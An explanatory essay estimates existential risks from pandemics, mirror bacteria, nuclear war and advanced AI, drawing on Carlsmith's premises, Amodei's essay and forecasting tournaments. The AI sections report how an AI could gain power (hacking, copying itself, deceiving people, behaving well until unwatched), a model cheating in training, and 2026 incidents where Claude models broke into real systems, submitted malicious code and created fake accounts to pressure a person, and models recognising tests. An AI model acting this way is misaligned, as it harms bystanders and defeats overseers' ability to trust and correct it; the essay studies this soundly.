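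Clancy (2024) argues in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. If so, the number of capable actors could grow quickly as skills spread, including with help from AI.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the danger of creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms for the same jobs. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so the scientists feared that people, animals and plants might all have weak defences against it. They also feared that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. Some of the scientists had previously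 worked towards creating mirror life. The group judged that it was at least a decade away, and asked that nobody build it unless strong evidence showed it to be safe. Later meetings, beginning in Paris in June 2025, discussed where research should stop, since mirror-image molecules that are not alive could be useful medicines.

Mirror life stands out among biological dangers because it could harm crops and wild ecosystems as well as people, so it would be harder to wait out on a remote island. It is also entirely avoidable, because it doesn't exist and nature is very unlikely to produce it. Nobody has tested how dangerous it would be, and a full test would require making it.

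### Turning forecasts into a peril rate

Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science is good for the world if it also brings dangerous biology closer. He supposes that at some point the yearly risk jumps because small groups become able to make deadly new viruses. He calls the period after the jump the "time of perils", though he means only perils from biology.

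One set of estimates for engineered disease comes from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks and submitted forecasts. Half were experts on particular risks, and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. One question asked for the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put it at 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, while the median expert put it at 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100.

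These are cumulative risks, and Clancy needed annual ones. The superforecasters' estimates imply a 98.5% chance of no such pandemic by 2050 and a 96% chance of none by 2100. If none occurs by 2050, the chance of none by 2100 is 96/98.5, or about 97.5%. The remaining 2.5% risk, spread evenly over fifty years, is about 0.05% a year. Every figure in this table was calculated the same way.

| Yearly chance of a pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
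|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

The experts expect the yearly risk from engineered disease to nearly double after 2030 and then fall steeply, which looks like a temporary period of greater danger. Clancy calls this weak evidence. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, and the forecasters' estimates differed by much more than the changes in the table.

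Neither group thinks engineered pandemics of this size are far more likely than natural ones. But the worst engineered pandemics could be more severe, because the upper limit on natural extinction risk covers natural pandemics and not engineered ones.

Clancy then combines such forecasts into a single number, d, the extra chance per year that any given person dies in a biological catastrophe. A 0.35% chance of a pandemic that kills 1% of people adds only 0.0035% to d. He argues that the tournament supports a d between 0.002%, based on the superforecasters' estimates, and 0.04%, based on the experts'.

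He judges whether that is a lot by comparing it with the benefits of science. In his simplest model, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild, and an extra year of science exposes both of them to the risk d. The benefits arrive late, so only the grandchild gets them. Higher income adds 0.125% to the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing, and a longer life adds 0.261%. The expected harm equals these benefits when 2d equals their sum, which means d is about 0.2%. In his preferred version of the model, the break-even value of d is 0.12%. Both values are well above even the experts' forecast, so by this measure science is still worth having.

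But d measures expected deaths, not existential risk. A d of 0.04% could come from a 4% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills one person in a hundred, or from a 0.04% yearly chance of one that kills everybody, which would add up to about a 4% chance of extinction per century. Clancy therefore models extinction separately, and there the gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates widens to a factor of 140. If the experts are right and the future is worth more than about a hundred years of present wellbeing, one version of his model no longer favours faster science. With the superforecasters' figures, it still does unless the future is worth enormously more than that.

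### Climate change

Climate change is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Mammals have lived on an Earth more than 10°C warmer than today's, and even very severe warming would leave large regions where people could live and grow food. Uncertainty about extreme warming is a reason not to put the risk at zero.

Warming could matter more by making other dangers worse. Failed harvests and large migrations might make wars more likely, and they would leave less food in reserve if a nuclear winter or a pandemic followed. If the strain raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.2%, the chance of a war within a century would rise from 63% to 70%. If one such war in a hundred ended humanity, the existential risk over the century would rise from 1% to 1.2%. An estimate of total risk should include those extra 0.2 percentage points only once, under either climate change or nuclear war, but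 it is not always clear where published lists of risks include them.

### Killing everyone, or failing to recover

Sceptics argue that it is much harder to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone. If a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, about eight million would remain, probably more than were alive when farming began. They would include islanders, people in remote settlements and the crews of ships and submarines. A pandemic would have to reach all of them to cause extinction, and they would try to keep it out.

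Suppose 100 isolated communities each have a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 38,000. But their fates may be linked. Soot from a nuclear war would darken the sky over all of them at once, and a germ that got past one community's defences might get past the others' for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the communities all survive or die out together, the chance that they all die out is 90%. The sceptical argument is therefore strong against diseases that spread from person to person, and weaker against dangers that change the whole environment.

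The usual reply is that a catastrophe can be existential even if some people survive, because humanity might never recover. Such a collapse may be easier to cause than extinction. People have already dug up most of the coal, oil and metal ore near the surface, so a second industrial revolution would have less to start with. A small population might also lose skills faster than it could write them down.

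There are still good reasons to expect recovery. After the last ice age ended, people in several parts of the world independently invented farming within a few thousand years of each other. Survivors would start with domesticated crops and animals, books, and cities full of refined metal. They would also have a lot of time. If recovery took 10,000 years, the chance of dying out from natural causes in that time would be 11% at the ceiling of 1 in 870 per century, and 1% at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000. But a recovered civilisation would eventually rediscover nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, and would have to get through the same dangers again.

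Failed recovery can still account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone, that one in ten would cause a worldwide collapse, and that one such collapse in ten would be permanent. Extinction then contributes about 0.1% per century and permanent collapse about 1%. There is even less evidence for the share of collapses that would be permanent than for the other figures, because no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide, let alone tried to rebuild.

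## Estimating the danger from advanced AI

Most people who think this is humanity's most dangerous period consider AI the greatest danger. Ord estimates a one in ten chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century, which is more than half of his one in six estimate for all causes together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites his one in ten figure.

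AI ranks so high partly because the usual reason for doubting that war or disease could kill everyone is weaker here. Soot and germs can kill a great many people, but they can't seek out the survivors, whereas an AI system with a goal could respond to whatever people did to stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone, if people permanently lost control of their future.

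### Misaligned AI that gains power

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith, a philosopher, is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people.

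Such a system could end up with the wrong goals because developers do not write its goals directly. They train it on a huge number of tasks and reinforce whatever behaviour scores well. A system with the goals its developers intended would score well, but so would one whose only goal was a high score. Whatever its goals, having more money and computing power and staying switched on will usually help it achieve them. A system that plans well may therefore seek power even if it has no hatred of humans. If it also understands that people are watching, it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it.

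It is harder for an AI to get power than to seek it. Carlsmith's list of methods includes hacking, running extra copies on rented or stolen computers, paying or deceiving people, and taking over automated factories and weapons. All of these have limits, because new technology takes laboratories and trial and error, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the defenders will have AI too. But Carlsmith doesn't assume that one system would take over the world. Many systems could together leave humans powerless, just as humans leave chimpanzees no say in what happens to them even though no single human rules the Earth.

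Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes this danger in Sagan's terms in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He ends by imagining the same story on thousands of worlds, where a species that gets through industrialisation and nuclear weapons then faces AI as its last and hardest test. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings.

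Amodei rejects the argument that training must produce power-seeking AI. He thinks it treats a vague story about incentives as a proof and wrongly assumes that an AI system pursues one narrow goal, when models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. He argues more modestly that training produces many strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of them will be persistent and destructive, and that the systems are becoming more capable. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it was a bad person, and started misbehaving in other ways. The company solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome. These results would have been hard to predict from a theory about power, which supports Amodei's criticism but is not very reassuring.

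He gives no probability, but says the odds are good if people act carefully. He runs a company that sells the technology, so he has a commercial interest in making AI sound powerful and the danger sound manageable.

### People who use AI to take power and keep it

AI that does exactly what it is told could still cause an existential catastrophe if the wrong people give the instructions. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei fears that autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would free dictators from that dependence, and that AI-generated propaganda and strategic advice would strengthen them further. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democratic governments and AI companies.

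The worst result would be value lock-in, which by definition lasts indefinitely. Past regimes ended because rulers died, armies changed sides, foreign rivals won wars, or a new generation stopped believing in the cause. A world government with an AI police force would have no foreign rivals and no army that could change sides. AI systems do not age, so a ruler could instruct them to keep enforcing his wishes after his death.

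To last indefinitely, however, a regime would need an extremely small chance of falling each year. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would probably fall within a century. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. No human institution has been anywhere near that stable. Those who take lock-in seriously reply that AI would remove the causes of past collapses, so past regimes are a poor guide. That is a fair reply, but it means their case rests on reasoning about technology that nobody has built yet.

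Lock-in could happen without a tyrant if the winners of a race to build AI sincerely believed in their values and designed systems to protect those values for ever. An estimate of existential risk should leave out mild cases of lock-in, such as the choice between two good constitutions, even though they could make the century decisive.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without a rebellious AI or a dictator. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, so each step towards replacing people makes sense to whoever takes it. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, since companies that depend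 less on human workers and customers can still lobby for laws that suit them.

Amodei has a similar worry about democracy, which he thinks ultimately depends on the economy being unable to run without the population. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies might become like one that lives off oil, with little reason to care what its citizens want.

The obvious objection is that people would notice and change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing a decision to a machine does not give up control if you can take the decision back. For this route to end in an existential catastrophe, people have to pass a point after which they can't take the decisions back. Forecasters will find this harder to estimate than a war or a pandemic, because there may be no single event to forecast.

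### Help with weapons

Few people can make a deadly virus, and those who can are mostly highly trained scientists with good careers to lose. Amodei fears AI will break this link between ability and restraint by guiding an angry amateur through the whole process. He says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas.

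Amodei thinks the best objection is that hardly anyone would want to carry out a biological attack. Such attacks take months of patience, can easily infect the attacker, and are hard to aim. He calls this flimsy protection, because one willing person among millions would be enough. But the attacks he has in mind would kill millions, which is far from an existential catastrophe. Mirror life is the exception, and he thinks an AI system far more capable than today's might find out how to make it much sooner than scientists would alone.

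Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even today's AI can raise existential risk by making other dangers worse, for example if competition over AI makes a war between great powers more likely. An estimate should count this extra risk only once, as with the effect of climate change on war.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith estimated the probability of the first route by splitting it into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiplied the results. In the table, "such systems" means systems with the three properties he described. The last column, which is not his, shows what his numbers imply if the first two premises are certain.

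| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running total | Running total if the first two are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 40% |
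| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 26% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

Carlsmith's estimate in April 2021 was about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%.

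Two people getting similar answers from the same six premises is weak confirmation, because much of the answer depends on which premises are chosen. Carlsmith also had limited confidence in his own figure. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his answer ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values.

### How multiplying goes wrong

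The most common mistake is to treat the premises as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling AI is a hard problem. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth premises each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the premises one at a time will give each 50% and multiply to get 12.5% for all three. The correct answer is 36%, nearly three times as high, because if the third premise is true, the other two probably are too. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities for this reason, but he admits that it is hard to fully imagine what you would believe if the earlier premises had come true.

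The number of premises also affects the estimate. People are usually reluctant to give any claim about the future a probability above 90%. If every premise is capped at 90%, the conclusion of a six-step argument can't get above 53%, and that of a twenty-step argument can't get above 12%, however good the argument is. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because by then he knew what answer to expect.

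*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might fall into catastrophe. If reaching safety requires four things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, then the chance of safety is 41% and the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 59%. Reluctance to give any single step a very high probability therefore lowers the estimated danger in Carlsmith's framing and raises it in Lifland's.

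A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made a simpler complaint, that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith replied there that refusing to split up a claim can hide how many things have to be true at once. Both are right, so it is worth trying an argument both split up and whole, and holding off on an estimate if the answers disagree badly.

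Carlsmith's figure is also a lower bound on the danger from AI. It excludes the other three routes, as well as catastrophes in which his premises don't all hold, for example because someone deploys a dangerous system that didn't look attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk over two centuries is 10% from misaligned AI, 3% from people who seize power, 2% from gradual loss of influence and 1% from AI-assisted weapons. If the routes are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99), or about 15%.

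### How soon, and how much that matters

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that the systems he described would be possible by 2070. Evidence from 2026 makes that look much too low.

The research organisation METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

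These numbers are uncertain. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the method, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

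METR's assessment was the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply changed its well-known forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group starts from a pace of 2 and raises it to the power of 0.8 to calculate that AI alone is multiplying the pace of progress by roughly 1.7. Unless companies deliberately slow down, the forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If the starting pace is 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives 1.3, and the case for 2027 is much weaker.

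The group's forecasts have moved around a good deal:

- In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI overtakes humans in 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, although their median dates were later.
- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.
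- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little and felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, they changed their minds. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. When a measurement with such wide error bars is so far from what a model predicted, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. It would be reasonable to move much of the way towards their new dates, but not all the way.

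The exact date when such systems arrive matters less for the next two centuries than the excitement about it suggests, because 2027 and 2060 both fall within the period. Treating the first two premises as certain raises Carlsmith's 5% only to about 10% (see the last column of the table). The rest of the disagreement is about the later premises.

Speed does affect those indirectly. Carlsmith expected people to learn from early accidents and correct the problem, but he named rapid, automated AI development as one of the main ways correction could fail. If AI research is doubling its pace, there will be less time between a warning and the next, more capable system. That is a reason to raise his 40% for the fifth premise, although nobody knows by how much.

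### What the 2026 incidents add

Until recently, most evidence of misaligned behaviour came from laboratory experiments, which critics called artificial. In 2026, some came from tests that accidentally reached the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide anything.

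The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During one of its tests, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran the project. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

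These incidents bear mainly on the third premise. They show that a leading company can train a system carefully, consider it fit to use, and still find it doing serious things that nobody wanted. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats having the wrong goals and seeking power as separate claims, and the incidents are much better evidence of wrong goals than of power-seeking. The models were trying to finish their assigned tasks, with no regard for bystanders. None of them tried to gain lasting control over anything, and the damage was far less than the trillion dollars in the fourth premise.

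Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, which looks like the correction that Carlsmith hoped for. But their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already warned in February that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. It also judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. The third premise becomes less likely if the newer models behave better because training has improved their aims, but if the cause is that they recognise a test, the result tells us little about how they would behave outside one.

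### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Some critics object to discussing AI catastrophe at all. In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Price (2023) replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he thinks the standard for a danger to the whole species should be at least that strict. This is a good answer to people who want to drop the subject, but it doesn't help decide whether the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 40%. Stronger objections dispute particular premises of the argument that AI is dangerous.

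*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argues that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but the trials still take years, and a hospital may then take several more to change how it works. The paper also argues that there is a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's figures for Anthropic mostly concern well-defined tasks, so they are compatible with this view. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, there will be time to notice problems and fix them, and the fifth premise deserves a probability much lower than 40%.

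Their argument is strongest against a sudden takeover and weaker against a gradual loss of human influence, which happens through the slow adoption they describe. It also depends on the people in charge being willing to wait, but a government that fears losing a war may give its AI systems authority long before a hospital would.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will improve itself into something vastly more intelligent than humans. He says its intelligence would have to grow very fast for a long time, but research normally gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. For example, keeping up the growth in the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that progress may also run into physical limits or be held back by the slowest part of the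 process.

In a simple model, whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up research. Suppose that the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, and that each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. If every doubling of ability also doubles the speed of research, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so physical limits would end the process. If every doubling of ability speeds up research by only 20%, the second takes fifteen months and the third nineteen, so progress slows down.

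The history of chips supports Thorstad less than it first appears to. The 18-fold increase in research effort was spread over about twenty doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. If AI speeds up its own research by more than that with each doubling, progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks seems stronger, because researchers with unlimited ideas would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. METR found no such bottleneck, but its finding covers only the next year, and Thorstad is concerned with many years of growth. In any case, Carlsmith's argument needs only systems that are better than people at enough of the things that bring power, not an intelligence explosion.

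Thorstad also challenges the claim that AI will seek power. Researchers have proved theorems showing, roughly, that keeping your options open is the best policy for most goals. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he argues that these theorems fall well short of showing that real AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Most people could achieve more of their goals if they ruled their country, but very few attempt a coup, partly because it would probably fail and partly because they think it would be wrong. A very capable AI system might have better odds, so a lot depends on whether training gives it something like that moral objection. Amodei and Thorstad disagree about the size of the danger, but they agree that a general argument about goals can't establish it.

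### The demand for a concrete path

Sceptics who doubt that a war or a pandemic could kill everyone also ask exactly how AI would do it. Sienicki and Sienicki concede a lot to these sceptics. They write that an argument for extinction has to explain why people would fail to intervene, survive and adapt, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest.

They then set out what would have to go wrong. Developers would have to fail to give the system the right aims, and testing would have to miss the mistake. Containment, regulation and emergency intervention would also have to fail, and the survivors would have to have no way to recover. The account includes no probability and, for safety reasons, no methods of causing harm. A sceptic can use this list of barriers to decide what to examine, but it does not show that anything could get past all of them.

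A common reply is that you can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat you. The comparison is only partly fair, because both chess players start with the same pieces, whereas AI would start with whatever computers and equipment people had given it. The lack of a known path to extinction is a good reason to lower an estimate of its probability. It is a weaker reason to lower an estimate of existential catastrophe, since people could permanently lose control of their future without everyone dying.

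### Why some people think catastrophe is nearly certain

At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) conclude in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building a superhuman AI would kill everyone. They argue that training rewards an AI's behaviour but leaves the goals behind that behaviour largely to chance. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. In their view, very few of the goals a superhuman AI might end up with would be best served by keeping people alive and free. They also argue that such a system would win any conflict with humans and that there would be no second attempt, so methods developed on systems too weak to take over would have to work the first time on one that could.

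In terms of Carlsmith's table, Yudkowsky and Soares put the last four premises close to 100%, whereas his own probabilities for them multiply to 10%. They disagree with him mainly about learning from mistakes. Carlsmith expects increasingly severe failures, many of which people will contain and learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lessons will stop applying once a system is able to overpower humanity.

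They may be right that nobody knows how to give an AI system precisely the goals its developers want. But confident pessimists have to multiply probabilities too, and to be 95% sure of catastrophe once such systems exist, they must give each of those four premises nearly 99% on average. That leaves almost no room for the possibility that training works imperfectly but well enough, that a system's goals turn out to be harmless, or that an early failure frightens governments into stopping. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that training goes wrong, but they can't support 99% confidence that it will go wrong in a way nobody manages to correct.

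## Combining expert judgments into one probability

Someone who has assessed each danger separately still needs to estimate the total risk. Several people have published estimates, and in 2022 a research group had 169 forecasters debate the question for four months.

### The published totals

The philosopher John Leslie, in *The End of the World* (1996), gave humanity about a 70% chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries. The table adds the three later totals that *High risk, low reward* cites and two from the 2022 tournament. The final column converts each figure to its equivalent for a full century, assuming constant risk.

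| Source | Event | Period | Estimate | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | 500 years | 30% | 6.9% |
| Rees, 2003 | Collapse of civilisation, including one that people recover from | To 2100 | 50% | Not comparable |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 20.5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | One in six | 16.7% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% | 7.6% |
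| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 1.3% |

The first four estimates average 29%, but it is hard to say what event that probability describes, because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Rees's 50% is mostly about collapse, which may not be permanent. If one collapse in ten were permanent, his figure would imply a 5% existential risk. Leslie's 30% covers a period five times as long as Ord's one in six, so his estimate of the risk per century is less than half of Ord's.

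The estimates are not independent either. Forecasters in the tournament saw Ord's figure for AI in their background material, so averaging his estimate with theirs would partly count his twice.

### What is inside Ord's one in six

Ord's largest estimate in *The Precipice* is 1 in 10, for AI. He gives 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. His estimates are 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all remaining natural causes.

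If these dangers are independent, they combine to about 18%, which is close to one in six given how much he rounds. The first few account for almost all of the total. Cutting the AI risk from 10% to 1% lowers the total to just under 10%, while raising the nuclear war risk tenfold adds less than one percentage point. Ord says that the total is very sensitive to the largest risks, which are among the least understood. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are meant "to show the right order of magnitude", and raises the concern that readers will anchor on them anyway.

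Ord also assumes in his one-in-six estimate that people will take the danger seriously and act on it. He thinks the risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book came out, Ord reconsidered four of the largest risks. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen, because projected emissions were lower and scientists had ruled out some of the more extreme ways the climate might respond to them. He thought the danger from nuclear war had risen with international tension and the prospect of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI, he saw changes in both directions. Climate change and nuclear war contribute so little to his total that even large revisions to their estimates would leave it at about one in six.

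### The 2022 tournament

Clancy's pandemic forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, 14 in biological risks and 13 in nuclear weapons, and others studied existential risk in general.

According to Clancy, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their own forecasts after every stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

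It is difficult to pay people for accurate forecasts when the outcome won't be known until 2100. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030 and for persuasive written arguments. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other participants will forecast.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. "Catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that the population fell below 5,000.

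The next table breaks these down by danger. The medians for AI come from Hadshar, those for disease from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* The experts in each row specialize in that danger, except in the last row, which covers all dangers together. Forecasters answered that question separately, so the last row is not a sum of the others.

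| Danger, by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural disease | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All dangers | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The two groups nearly agree about catastrophes from natural disease, for which there are centuries of records. They disagree most about extinction from engineered disease, for which there are no records, and their estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred.

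Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often the group expects a catastrophe to cause extinction. For superforecasters, it is about one nuclear catastrophe in 50 and one AI catastrophe in 6. The experts' figures imply one in 15 for nuclear weapons and one in 4 for AI. The higher ratios for AI fit the argument that an AI system could pursue survivors, while soot from a nuclear war could not. Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war is lower than the nuclear experts' 0.55%, even though his definition of the outcome is broader, so he is not more pessimistic than everyone else about every risk.

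### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's forecasts, although the organisers had hoped the two groups would learn from each other and converge. Their forecasts of extinction from engineered disease grew further apart during the tournament, as the superforecasters cut their median roughly tenfold and the experts raised theirs slightly.

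Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Another possible explanation is that the arguments were not very good. Participants discussed 59 questions, mostly in written comment threads, and some complained of waiting a week for a reply. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. The institute called back a few participants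 in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their forecasts.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. It reports that the two sides still disagreed after spending more time on fewer questions. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

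### How the early forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups badly underestimated AI. This table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

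| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
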